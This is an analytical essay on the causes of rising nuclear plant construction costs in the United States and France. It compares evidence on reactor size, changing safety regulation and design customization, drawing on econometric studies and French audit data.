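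Cantor and Hewlett, who had worked on the 1986 report, later published a similar study, *The economics of nuclear power* (1988). It found a large direct saving from building larger reactors, which longer construction canceled. Canterbery, in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, reports the study's direct saving as 47% for a doubling of size. Healey lists its elasticity as +0.145, which means that doubling a reactor's size raises its cost per kilowatt by about 11%. This figure presumably includes the effect of construction time.

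Cantor and Hewlett's is the only positive elasticity among the 14 that Healey collected from published studies of nuclear plants. Twelve are negative and one is zero. The median is −0.245, or a saving of about 16% per doubling of unit size. Many of these estimates may overstate the savings, though, if they leave out the cost of longer construction. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* cites two of the same studies, by Zimmerman and McCabe, as evidence that larger reactors cost more per megawatt, but Healey records savings for both. A mix-up between the direct and net effects of size could explain the contradiction.

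Other studies from the 1980s found little benefit from size. Rothwell (1986), in *Steam-Electric Scale Economies and Construction Lead Times*, estimated cost and construction time together and could not reject the hypothesis that size had no effect on the cost per kilowatt of nuclear plants. Krautmann and Solow (1988), in *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation*, concluded that larger reactors were unlikely to make nuclear power cheaper, although putting several reactors at one plant could be efficient.

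More recent estimates range from a large saving to a large penalty:

| Source | Reactors | Direct elasticity | Net elasticity | Change in cost per kilowatt if size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 67 in the US | −0.57 | +0.32 | +25% |
| Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* | 128 observations, US and France | −0.77 | −0.53 | −31% |
| *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* | 29 French pairs | +1.05 | Not estimated | +107%, before any effect of delay |

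Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel agree with EIA that size saves money directly and that delay is expensive. They estimate that a 1% longer construction time raises overnight cost by 1.9%, compared with 1.2% in EIA's earlier study. But they find that size adds much less to construction time. In their estimate, a reactor 10% larger takes only about 1% longer to build, compared with about 7% in EIA's.

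Whether large reactors are cheaper depends largely on how much longer they take to build. Given Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's other estimates, the savings disappear once a 10% larger reactor takes about 4% longer. They also studied construction times in six countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, where a 10% larger reactor took 2.5% to 4% longer, depending on how they adjusted for changes over time. Combining results from different samples gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests the true net saving could be anywhere from nothing to the 31% in the table.

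Electricity demand may explain part of the disagreement. Utilities often slowed construction when they no longer expected to need a plant soon, and EIA acknowledged that they may have done this more often with large plants. EIA had no measure of expected demand for most of its reactors, so some of the delay it attributed to size may have come from weak demand. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel included such a measure and found that construction took much longer when expected demand was weak. This makes their later estimate somewhat more convincing, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

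### Why the French data cannot settle the question

The French elasticity of +1.05, apparently the best evidence for the unit-size case, is much weaker than it looks. EDF built its smallest reactors first and its largest last, so it had more experience when it built the large ones, which also took longer to finish. Across the 29 pairs, the correlation is 0.87 between size and total experience, 0.82 between size and construction time, and 0.77 between experience and construction time. There are no large reactors from the early years or small ones from the late years to allow a fair comparison.

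The data can barely separate these factors. An ordinary regression gives an elasticity of −0.25 with a standard error of 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a large saving to a large penalty. The standard error is about nine times as large as it would be if size were uncorrelated with the other variables.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried to get around this with principal component regression, which combines overlapping variables into a few weighted sums and estimates the effect of each sum. The most important sum gives nearly equal weight to size, experience and construction time. When they converted the result back into separate effects, the three variables had nearly equal standardized coefficients (0.206, 0.209 and 0.212) because the method had divided a shared effect into three similar parts. The result shows that costs rose while all three were rising, but not which of them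 was responsible.

The estimate is also implausibly large. Between the first French series and the N4, reactor size grew by 62% and construction time doubled. The published coefficients for those two variables imply that cost per megawatt should have risen by a factor of about 3.3, but the audit figures show a factor of only 1.65. A line fitted through the same 29 pairs with size as the only variable gives an elasticity of about 0.5, and even that includes the effects of everything else that changed as reactors grew.

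The negative elasticity that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found does not prove that size lowered costs in France. Only 29 of the 128 observations are French, so the estimate mostly describes the United States. American utilities chose many different reactor sizes, which makes it easier to separate the effect of size from that of experience in the combined data. Size may well have raised costs in France, but no statistical method can reliably estimate its effect there because everything in the French program changed together.

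### How much of the increase could size explain?

Even under the estimates most favorable to the unit-size case, larger reactors explain very little of the US cost increase. According to Healey, the average new American reactor grew 68%, from 721 megawatts in 1971 to 1,210 in 1996. That growth would raise the cost per kilowatt by about 18% with EIA's net elasticity, or about 8% with Cantor and Hewlett's. The actual increase was 600% or more. For unit size to explain a 600% increase, the elasticity would have to be about 3.75, nearly 12 times EIA's figure.

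EIA discusses the possibility that costs climb steeply above some threshold size, which a single elasticity could obscure. But size also doesn't explain why costs rose within each of the four standard American designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined, since reactors of one design are similar in size. South Korea built large reactors without the same rise in costs, an exception that *Four Ways to Scale Up* acknowledges.

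In France costs rose much less, so size could account for a larger share of the increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, the growth in unit size between the first series and the N4 would raise costs by about 27%, a little under half of the 65% increase in the audit figures. That is a rough guess, for the reasons above, but size could have been an important cause in France even though it was a minor one in the United States.

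Large size may also have made other problems worse. In a later outlook, the EIA listed overestimated savings from larger plants and the difficulty of managing "mega projects" among the causes of rising American costs, alongside new safety rules and licensing problems. These causes interact, because a plant that takes longer to build is exposed to more new rules. American plants begun in 1966 and 1967 took about seven and a half years to build, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 took 11, so if the government issued new rules at a steady pace, the later plants would have faced almost 50% more of them during construction. Smaller reactors built faster would have faced fewer, but the cost of each change would still have depended on what the rules required.

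## The case that safety regulation caused it

American regulators issued new safety rules throughout the 1970s and applied many of them to plants already under construction. Workers tore out finished work and redid it while other crews waited, and interest accrued on the money already spent. According to IFP, most observers blame tighter regulation for the rising cost of labor at American plants. Pielke goes further and calls the whole increase a policy choice, since several other countries avoided it.

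### How the American rules multiplied

Until the early 1970s, a small alliance controlled American nuclear policy: the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated reactors, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up this alliance and forced a new kind of regulation.

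*Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* (Cooper, 2012) lists defects that regulators and their advisers found in the few small reactors then running. Control rods stuck or broke, large pipes cracked, and some safety systems turned out, even after extensive testing, not to be wired as designed. Regulators had expected good operating experience to let them relax some standards, but these defects gave them reasons to tighten standards instead.

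In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction in Maryland, that the new National Environmental Policy Act required the AEC to weigh environmental harm for every license, even if no opponent raised the issue. The AEC rewrote its rules and added backfit requirements, which affected 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, by Ted Nordhaus, reports that licensing stopped for two years. Plants completed under the new rules took over two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. Some of the extra cost came from environmental rules, such as those on warm cooling water released into rivers, that had little to do with reactor safety.

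The AEC had also adopted 18 quality-assurance criteria in 1970. Builders had to record who did each piece of safety-related work, what material they used, and who checked the work. If the records for a weld went missing, the builder might have to reinspect or replace the weld, even if it was sound.

Regulators also published guides describing the methods they would accept. A utility could propose a different method, but it had to convince the regulator's staff. The number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, about one new guide every three weeks.

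In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam sealing the wall. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled emergency cooling systems and their backups, because cables for both ran close together. The NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator that January, responded with costly new fire rules.

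Four years later, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. The NRC paused licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements for existing and new plants. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, said the agency had previously limited itself to requirements "consistent with the commercial viability of nuclear power." After the accident, the NRC's chairman told the industry that safety would come first.

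### How one backfit adds cost

The fire rules show how a backfit works. The NRC wanted every plant to keep at least one working set of the cables needed to shut the reactor down safely. Its 1980 rule gave owners of older plants three main ways to protect the second set from a fire in the first:

- a barrier that resists fire for three hours
- 20 feet of space with nothing flammable in it, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers
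- a one-hour barrier, plus detectors and sprinklers

The agency reviewed plants still under construction against similar guidance.

At a half-built plant, engineers first trace every shutdown cable to find places where the two sets run too close together. Workers then move one set or wrap it in fire-resistant material. To move it, they pull out the cables and their trays, cut new openings through concrete walls and hang new trays. The trays add weight, so engineers must recheck that the supports would survive an earthquake. Wrapping a cable traps heat, which lowers the current it can safely carry, so a wrapped cable may need to be thicker. Inspectors then check all the new work and its records. Meanwhile, crews who planned to install pipes or air ducts in the same space have to wait.

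Most of the cost comes from the timing of the rule. Suppose an owner has spent $1 billion on a plant, pays 6% real interest and has installed $10 million worth of cable when the new rule requires a layout that costs $12 million (all figures are invented).

| Extra cost over the original plan | Rule known before design | Rule issued after installation |
|---|---|---|
| New layout | $2 million | $12 million |
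| Removing the old cables | 0 | $3 million |
| Redesign and inspection | 0 | $5 million |
| Running the site for three more months | 0 | $9 million |
| Three months of interest | 0 | $15 million |
| Total | $2 million | $44 million |

More than half of the $44 million comes from the delay, and the owner could avoid that part if other work continued during the changes.

In his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst who campaigned against nuclear power at the time, cited an industry group's estimate that new requirements had together roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering. Because the rules kept changing, builders could not say in advance what a job would involve, so utilities hired them on cost-plus contracts, which gave builders little reason to save money.

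The Congressional Budget Office estimated in the late 1970s that each month of delay in getting a construction permit cost $8.9 million. Komanoff (1985), in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, argues that much of the apparent cost of delay is illusory. At 10% interest, customers are no worse off with a $3.3 billion reactor next year than with a $3 billion reactor today, because they start paying a year later. This holds only if they can do without the electricity in the meantime. Komanoff also notes that River Bend in Louisiana took less time than average to build but had the fourth-highest real cost per kilowatt in the industry.

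### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

Lovering and colleagues calculated that reactors under construction at the time of the accident and later completed had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke cites these ratios as evidence of physical rework and redesign, since overnight cost excludes interest. The gap is similar in Cooper's data, where the average cost rose from $1,065 to $3,448 per kilowatt in 2009 dollars and the average construction time from 6.0 to 11.7 years.

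These ratios overstate the effect of the accident because the comparison groups plants by completion date, which puts slow projects in the later group. A plant begun in 1971 counts as pre-accident if it took seven years to build and post-accident if it took twelve, whatever caused the delay.

Costs were also rising before 1979. In Cooper's data, the later plants started operating an average of 12 years after the earlier ones. If costs had risen by about 10% a year, the cost gap between the two groups would have been just as large without the 1979 accident. Komanoff puts the real increase from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s at 14% a year, and Cooper found that the exponential trend in costs before the accident continued with little change afterward.

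Some critics conclude from the early increase that regulation was not the cause. Nordhaus replies that costs rose in two steps, after Calvert Cliffs and after Three Mile Island, and that both followed major rule changes. Regulators did tighten the rules before 1979, but at 14% a year costs rise by 25% in less than two years, so the step after Calvert Cliffs explains little of the increase. A steady accumulation of rules fits the record better than two steps. Some of the early increase was also unrelated to rules, because construction prices rose about 2% a year faster than consumer prices, according to *Costs of nuclear power plants* (2012), which would add 27% over 12 years.

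Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to isolate the effect of the accident by adjusting for reactor size, experience, electricity demand and the general trend. They found that the accident lengthened construction in the United States by about 31% and had no significant effect in France. Their model also links construction time to cost, which implies that the delay raised American overnight costs by about 69%, or about 34% in another version of the model. Even the higher figure is far below the 180% increase in the simple comparison.

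The contrast with France is good evidence that the American response to the accident raised costs. The contrast is less clear in the same researchers' data on six countries, where construction took about 55% longer in the United States after the accident and 15% longer elsewhere. The estimates also reflect the effects of everything else that changed from 1979 on, including a steep rise in American interest rates.

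### What counting rules can show

Cooper measured regulation more directly by counting the rules in force when construction of each reactor began and the rules added before it was finished. Each rule in force at the start was associated with a 1.79% higher overnight cost, and each rule added during construction was associated with an increase of about 1%. Once the model included these counts, the accident had no significant additional effect on cost or construction time. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* gives the 1.79% figure as 0.179%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.

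Reactors completed after the accident started with 47 more rules than earlier ones and faced 32 more new rules during construction. By Cooper's estimates, those differences would slightly more than triple costs, which is almost exactly the increase that occurred. But the model also includes separate effects for construction time, the number of reactors under construction and several other factors. Including them implies a ninefold increase, so the published estimates and averages are inconsistent. The 1.79% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much each rule added to costs.

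A more basic problem with any count of rules is that its estimated effect can include the effects of almost anything else that grew over the same period. Cooper's count rises from 3 in 1970 to 143 in 1978. The problem is worse in some other studies. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* lists increases of 14% and 10% as the regulatory effects in studies by Zimmerman and by Cantor and Hewlett, but both figures are simply time trends. A count also gives a new reporting form the same weight as an extra cooling system.

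Coal plants are a useful comparison because the same utilities built them under the same inflation. Komanoff found that a nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much per kilowatt as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. In the 1980s the ratio reached 2.0 to 2.5, even though coal plants had to install expensive pollution controls. About half of the final cost of a nuclear plant therefore came from causes that affected reactors much more than coal plants. Safety rules and the complexity of large reactors are both obvious candidates.

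Local politics may also have affected reactors more than coal plants. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that pro-environmental attitudes and policies were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. The paper presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition raises costs.

### Strict rules, changing rules and poor management

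A strict rule can be expensive even if it never changes. Nordhaus gives the example of the EPR, a recent French design with a double containment building and four independent backup cooling systems. It needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. Changes to the rules, which the physicist Bernard Cohen called "regulatory turbulence" in the American case, can also add expense even when the final requirement is modest, as with the cables.

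The remedy depends on whether reactors cost more because the rules kept changing or because they were strict. A country can settle changing rules before construction starts without accepting less safety, but it has to loosen strict rules or find cheaper ways to comply with them. Pielke wants a law that would let regulators order design changes during construction only after finding a substantial hazard. Nordhaus wants to reconsider how much safety reactors need.

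Komanoff complained in 1985 that most analysts did not separate the effect of rule changes from the effect of strict rules. Cooper's model does, at least roughly. Each rule added during construction was associated with about 18 more days of building time, while each rule already in force at the start was associated with about 25 fewer. Both kinds were associated with higher costs. The results suggest that rule changes caused the delays and that strict rules also raised costs, but the model overpredicts the total increase.

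Owners also responded to the rules very differently. Among American reactors completed in 1986, costs ranged from about €2,000 per kilowatt at Catawba 2 in South Carolina to €6,250 at Hope Creek in New Jersey, in 2010 euros, although the same safety regulator oversaw both. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1984 congressional study that found enough utilities had built reactors at acceptable cost to show that the industry could overcome its difficulties. Many owners had little reason to try, because state regulators usually let them recover their costs from customers.

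But poor management cannot explain the whole increase either, because costs rose for well-run projects too. Even the cheapest reactor of 1986 cost more than three times as much per kilowatt as Turkey Point 3 in Florida, which cost about €600 per kilowatt in 1972.

Retrofits added 28% to capital costs on average, according to the reference website What Is Nuclear. It reports that utilities chose 38% of this work themselves to improve operations, and that only 12% resulted from Three Mile Island.

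At the Shoreham plant on Long Island, the regulator's role is hard to separate from everyone else's. NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, expected the plant to cost at least five times its first estimate. In a comment on Pielke's essay, a reader who claims to have been the NRC's project manager for Shoreham recalls that the owner had to add a new building for emergency generators at the end because the original manufacturer had ignored the quality-assurance rules. Local and state officials also refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never ran above 5% of full power.

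Komanoff now puts more weight on management. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), he supports building new reactors and blames the high cost of the recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on an incompetent owner that had also mismanaged two earlier reactors there.

### Why a growing fleet may need stricter rules

Komanoff's 1981 book also proposed that the rules kept tightening because regulators tried to keep the total risk of an accident from growing as utilities planned more reactors. The AEC's safety advisers wrote in 1965 that more and larger reactors, closer to cities, would make stricter design standards desirable. In 1973 AEC staff judged that the few plants then operating had an acceptably small chance of failing to shut down in an emergency, but recommended design improvements because the overall chance would grow as utilities built more plants.

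If N reactors each have an annual probability p of a serious accident, the expected number of serious accidents per year is N × p. To keep this number constant, regulators have to halve p every time N doubles. If each halving adds 20% to the cost of a reactor, cost rises by 20% with every doubling of the fleet, which is a learning rate of −20%.

In this account, negative learning results from growth itself, even if builders get better at their work. Larger reactors near cities strengthen the effect, because each accident could do more harm. But the mechanism would have to be very strong to explain the American record by itself. To match Healey's learning rate of −76%, each halving of risk would have to raise costs by 76%.

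Komanoff added that more operating reactors reveal more defects, which lead to new rules for every plant under construction. Slower growth would therefore ease the pressure for new rules but not end it.

Cooper and Pielke both cite Komanoff, but Cooper argues that reactors are expensive because they are dangerous, while Pielke uses Komanoff's count of regulatory guides to argue that policy made them expensive. They disagree partly about how much total risk a country should accept. A regulator could hold risk constant per unit of electricity rather than in total, reasoning that twice as many reactors also bring twice the benefit. Growth in the number of reactors would then not by itself be a reason to tighten the rules. France's program also shows that a fleet can grow without costs rising as much as they did in the United States.

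### The dispute over low doses of radiation

American plants have to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are below the legal limits. This principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so even the smallest dose carries some risk.

In 1975 the NRC set a dollar threshold for applying this principle to routine releases. Plants had to add equipment if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it prevented among people living within 50 miles. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.

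Suppose 2 million people live near a plant, and a better filter would cut the average dose by 0.01 millirem a year, a tiny fraction of natural background radiation. That would avoid 20 person-rem a year, so the rule would justify spending up to $20,000 a year. Under the linear model, with a typical estimate of one cancer death per 2,000 person-rem, the filter would prevent one death per century.

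Nordhaus objects that harm on this scale is entirely theoretical, because researchers could not detect it even by following a large population for a long time. At Three Mile Island, the average dose to the 2 million people living nearby was about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and long-term studies detected no health effects. Defenders of the linear model answer that a real effect could be too small to detect and that regulators should err on the side of caution.

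Critics of ALARA also worry that "reasonably" could mean whatever the owner can afford. Any saving elsewhere in the plant would then become a reason to spend more on reducing doses, and nuclear power would never get cheaper. A fixed limit on required spending per person-rem avoided prevents this, but only where regulators apply one.

ALARA probably explains little of the rise in construction costs. It covers routine releases and workers' exposure, while many of the most expensive rules of the 1970s, such as those on fires, earthquakes and backup cooling, were meant to prevent accidents. The dispute over low doses affects those rules indirectly. If low doses are harmless, a large accident would cause fewer deaths than the linear model predicts, and the authorities could evacuate a smaller area. But high doses would still be dangerous, and the owner would still lose the plant.

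### What the added safety was worth

Construction costs don't include the value of preventing accidents through safety rules. For early reactors, they also left out much of the risk. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents after General Electric threatened to stop developing reactors unless it was protected. Cooper argues that this shifted the risk to the public and weakened companies' incentive to make their plants safe.

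A rough calculation shows how much the rules would have to reduce accident risk to justify their cost. In Cooper's data, plants completed after Three Mile Island cost about $2,400 per kilowatt more than earlier ones, which adds up to $120 billion for 50 gigawatts of capacity. Cooper reports estimates of up to $250 billion for the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. If the rules caused the entire cost increase, they would need to prevent, on average, about half of one such accident over the 40-year operation of some 50 reactors. That means lowering each reactor's annual chance of such an accident by about 1 in 4,000.

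The world's reactors have had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the rules look too expensive unless American reactors would have been unusually dangerous without them. If the rules caused only half of the cost increase, they would need to lower the annual risk per reactor by about 1 in 8,000, which is close to the worldwide accident rate. The result depends too heavily on these assumptions to settle whether the rules were worth their cost.

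The value of safety also justifies strict rules better than it justifies rules that change after a plant is designed. In the cable example, the owner could have had the same protection for $2 million if the rule had come before the design. The other $42 million bought no additional safety. But regulators can't always know what rule is needed before a plant is designed. Few people had thought hard enough about how the cables at Browns Ferry were arranged until the plant caught fire.

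### Why French costs rose under stable rules

France is the hardest case for the regulatory explanation to account for. It had no independent nuclear safety authority until 2006. EDF built the country's 58 reactors under the supervision of government officials, without the court rulings and waves of retroactive rules that American utilities faced. Construction costs still rose by a factor of about 1.65 between the first reactor series and the last, so costs can rise even when regulation is fairly stable.

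Nordhaus replies that safety costs can be built into a design. French costs rose with each new class of reactor, and the later classes included more safety features. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* found that French reactors with better safety indicators, such as fewer unplanned automatic shutdowns, cost more. In the combined French and American data, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a 1% larger stock of nuclear patents was associated with 1.4% higher construction costs. They suggest that most of the innovation was aimed at safety and made reactors safer but more expensive.

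This reply makes the theory harder to test. If regulation includes every safety feature that EDF's own engineers chose, almost any new design supports the regulatory explanation. The reply also cannot separate the effects of safety features from those of reactor size, because both increased with each new French series.

French costs rose much less than American costs, which gives the regulatory case more support. American costs rose at least sevenfold, and even if everything that raised French costs had the same effect in the United States, a more than fourfold increase would remain unexplained. Rules that changed during construction could explain much of it, but the United States, unlike France, also had dozens of utilities and several competing reactor makers, which built many different versions of their plants.

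## The case that customization caused it

An American utility ordering a reactor in the 1970s could choose among four reactor makers and about a dozen architect-engineers. The reactor maker supplied the core, the vessel and the control mechanisms, which made up only about 10% of the plant's cost. Each architect-engineer designed the rest in its own way, including the cooling systems, steam systems and control room. Construction usually began with about 15% of the design complete. Even plants that utilities intended as copies came out noticeably different if they started at different times.

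According to the customization explanation, American costs rose because of this lack of repetition. Suppose a country builds 96 reactors. If one firm builds them all to one design, it doubles its experience more than six times. If 12 firms each build two reactors of each of four designs, each firm doubles its experience with a design only once. If each doubling cuts costs by 8%, the single firm's last reactor costs 42% less than its first, while each of the 12 firms saves only 8% on its second reactor of a design.

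Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel sort 99 American reactors into 14 models and 58 French reactors into six, which is about seven reactors per model in the United States and ten in France. The gap is wider when they also consider who built the reactors. The average American reactor followed two finished reactors of the same model by the same architect-engineer, and the average French reactor followed nine. They must have counted some of the six French models as one to get nine, because counting them separately would give at most five, but even five is more than double the American figure.

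Customization also seems to have hurt American plants after they opened. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* found that they performed worse because the industry was split among several reactor types and few sites had more than one reactor.

### When variety is worth paying for

Standardizing early is also risky, because a country may settle on a bad design. *Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) analyzes the trade-off between building several designs to learn which is best and building one repeatedly to learn how to build it more cheaply.

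To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a country plans 16 reactors and can choose between two designs. The first reactor of the worse design costs 100, but nobody knows in advance which design that is. Each doubling of experience with a design cuts its cost by 8%, and experience with one design doesn't help with the other.

| Strategy | Total cost if the better design is 20% cheaper | Total cost if it is 2% cheaper |
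|---|---|---|
| Pick one design at random and build 16 | 1,148 (on average) | 1,263 (on average) |
| Build one of each, then 14 more of the cheaper | 1,064 | 1,280 |
| Build eight of each | 1,232 | 1,355 |

Trying both designs is worthwhile if they differ by more than about 5%. Building both indefinitely is the most expensive choice either way, because the country pays to compare them but never uses the result.

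The example assumes that the country waits for the results of the first two reactors, and in practice that wait can take a decade. Rothwell (2001) applied the argument to China in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*. China was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors, partly because of how it had to finance them. Rothwell suggested that this variety could be a sensible first stage if China later standardized on one design, deliberately tried to learn from the differences, and perhaps ran the plants before choosing.

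American utilities tried a variety of designs but never reached the second stage, choosing one. They ordered most of their reactors before the first large ones had run for long, and no one had the authority to choose a design for all of them. France relied on others for much of the experimentation. Libmann (2000) writes in *Safety by design* that EDF and the French government took a license from the American company Westinghouse to benefit from its experience and from knowledge accumulated elsewhere, especially in the United States.

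### The six French series

EDF ordered its reactors in series, and each series made technical changes. The changes listed below are mainly from the French nuclear safety authority (ASN)'s *Complementary safety assessments*, and the construction times are from Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012). The last column averages the costs that the Cour des comptes' full audit report, *Les coûts de la filière électronucléaire* (2012), gives for each pair of reactors.

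| Series | Reactors | Capacity (MW) | Main changes | Average months to build | Cost per MW (million 2010 euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | Licensed Westinghouse design | 63 | 0.87 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | New building layout, extra intermediate cooling system | 65 | 1.07 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | Close to CP1 | 67 | 1.12 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | Fourth steam generator, double concrete containment wall | 78 | 1.28 |
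| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | Different fuel building and some systems | 90 | 1.22 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | French design with new steam generators, pumps, turbine and computerized control room | 126 | 1.44 |

EDF and the reactor maker Framatome moved away from the Westinghouse design gradually. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives four reasons for the final break, which came with the N4. The license agreements were running out, French companies had become skilled enough to design their own reactor, and EDF wanted to use its operating experience. It calls the fourth, the lessons of Three Mile Island, the most important, because engineers could fully rework the control room only in a new design.

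Grubler doubts that safety was a main motive. In his account, EDF wanted bigger units, equipment makers wanted more French components, and the state nuclear research agency, the CEA, wanted technological leadership. The N4 turbine supports his account. Its designers cut the number of bladed wheels from 60 to 28 and made the machine 7 meters shorter and 2% more efficient, all of which served economic goals. But the computerized control room, which had a safety motive, caused some of the worst trouble. The Cour des comptes largely attributes the rise in French costs to stricter safety requirements.

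Grubler also blames the "frenchifying" of the Westinghouse design in the P'4 series, but the audit figures show that the cost per kilowatt fell by 4% from P4 to P'4. His estimates, made before the audit, showed a 22% rise.

### What happened to costs within a series

If repetition lowers costs, later reactors in a series should be cheaper than earlier ones, and the audit seems to show that they were. The first two reactors at Paluel, which opened the P4 series, cost €1.53 million per megawatt, and the next two at the same site cost €1.16 million, or 24% less. Nine French sites received a second pair of the same series, and the second pair was cheaper at eight of them. The median saving was 22%.

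Most of this saving probably comes from shared facilities rather than learning. The Cour des comptes explains that the first reactors on a site cost more because later ones share some of their facilities. Paluel 3 and 4 entered service only four months after Paluel 1 and 2, so their builders could not have waited to see how the first pair turned out. Yet the saving at Paluel is close to the median for all nine sites, which leaves little for learning to explain.

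A fairer test compares only the first pair at each site, since every such pair had to pay for its own shared facilities.

| Series | First pair in the series | Its cost per MW (million 2010 euros) | Average for first pairs at later sites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | Fessenheim 1 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.89 | +6% |
| CP1 | Dampierre 1 and 2 | 1.17 | 1.21 | +3% |
| CP2 | Saint-Laurent 1 and 2 | 1.12 | 1.20 | +7% |
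| P4 | Paluel 1 and 2 | 1.53 | 1.21 | −21% |
| P'4 | Cattenom 1 and 2 | 1.36 | 1.22 | −10% |
| N4 | Chooz 1 and 2 | 1.64 | 1.25 | −24% |

Costs fell in the three series of larger reactors and rose slightly in the three 900-megawatt series. Dessus, a critic of nuclear economics, compared the average cost of each series with that of its first reactors and found much the same split. That costs didn't fall in CP1 isn't strong evidence against learning, because three of its four sites opened within about a month of each other. But costs also rose in CP2, which had more time between sites.

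Even where costs fell, the pattern looks like a one-time charge for a new design at the first site rather than a learning curve. In the P4 series, the cost dropped to €1.13 million at Saint-Alban and then rose to €1.29 million at Flamanville. In the P'4 series, it dropped to €1.14 million at Belleville, and the last two sites cost about €1.25 million or more. If so, repetition still saves money by spreading the charge over more reactors, but reactors after the first few hardly get any cheaper to build.

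The N4 series shows what such a charge can include. EDF had to replace one level of the control system in 1990 and 1991. After delivery to Chooz, the new system ran slowly and malfunctioned because its designers had underestimated how much data it would carry. Civaux received later versions of the software. EDF also deliberately delayed both plants because France already had too much generating capacity. Chooz took longer than Civaux, with each franc outstanding for an average of 10 years rather than 7.6.

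Even the four N4 reactors were not identical. Civaux had composite pipes, a new type of concrete and a different cooling arrangement for its safety equipment. Before the audit, Grubler estimated that Civaux 2 was by far the most expensive reactor in France. His estimate made costs seem to rise within the N4 series when they had actually fallen.

The statistical evidence for learning within the French series is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* estimates that each earlier reactor of the same type lowers cost by 0.6% and each earlier reactor of the same size class lowers it by 0.5%, while each earlier French reactor of any kind raises it by 1.2%. Building another reactor of the same type adds to all three counts, so the effects nearly cancel.

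The paper's appendix also assigns several costs to the wrong reactors. It lists Tricastin 3 and 4 at €1.25 million per megawatt, but the Cour des comptes gives €0.82 million, which makes them the cheapest pair in the country. These errors don't change the overall increase in French costs, but they could distort any estimate of learning from one pair to the next.

### Learning by the same firm with the same model

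Combining French and American reactors gives a better test, because the American ones vary in both model and builder. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel did this with 128 observations, counting each pair of French reactors as one.

Cost and construction time affect each other. Delay raises cost, a utility in a hurry may pay extra to finish sooner, and trouble on site increases both cost and construction time. A simple regression would mix up these effects, so the researchers estimated two linked equations, one for construction time and one for cost. For this they needed a variable that changes construction time without directly changing cost. They chose the expected growth of national electricity demand, since a utility that expects weak demand has little reason to hurry.

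They then divided earlier reactors into four groups, according to whether the same architect-engineer had built them and whether they were the same model.

| Earlier reactors | Direct effect on cost when their number doubles | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same model | −9% | No clear effect |
| Same firm, other models | No clear effect | +2% |
| Other firms, same model | No clear effect | No clear effect |
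| Other firms, other models | No clear effect | +10% |

Only a firm's own experience with the same reactor model lowered cost. Neither its total experience across all models nor all firms' combined experience with one model produced a statistically significant saving. This is the best evidence for the customization case. It suggests that the people who coordinate the work hold the useful knowledge, and that a firm cannot obtain it just by buying a proven design.

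Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimate implies a saving of about 8% on the second reactor, not the 12.4% they report. Their 2014 slides label the experience variable as a logarithm, so the coefficient of −0.124 is an elasticity, and doubling experience multiplies cost by 2^(−0.124), or about 0.92. The abstract of the version they published in 2015 repeats the finding of a saving but gives no percentage.

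The saving on the second reactor is uncertain. Within the margin of error, the direct effect could be anywhere from about 5% to 14% per doubling. An alternative version of the model, in which most of the learning comes early, implies a 14% saving on the second reactor. By the eighth reactor, the two versions give similar savings of 23% and 24% relative to the first.

The results on construction time are harder to interpret. Experience with other reactor models is associated with longer construction, which Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel attribute to knowledge not transferring between different reactors. But that would explain only why such experience doesn't shorten construction, not why construction takes longer. In the United States, the number of reactors finished by other firms grew along with the number of safety rules, so it may be a proxy for regulation.

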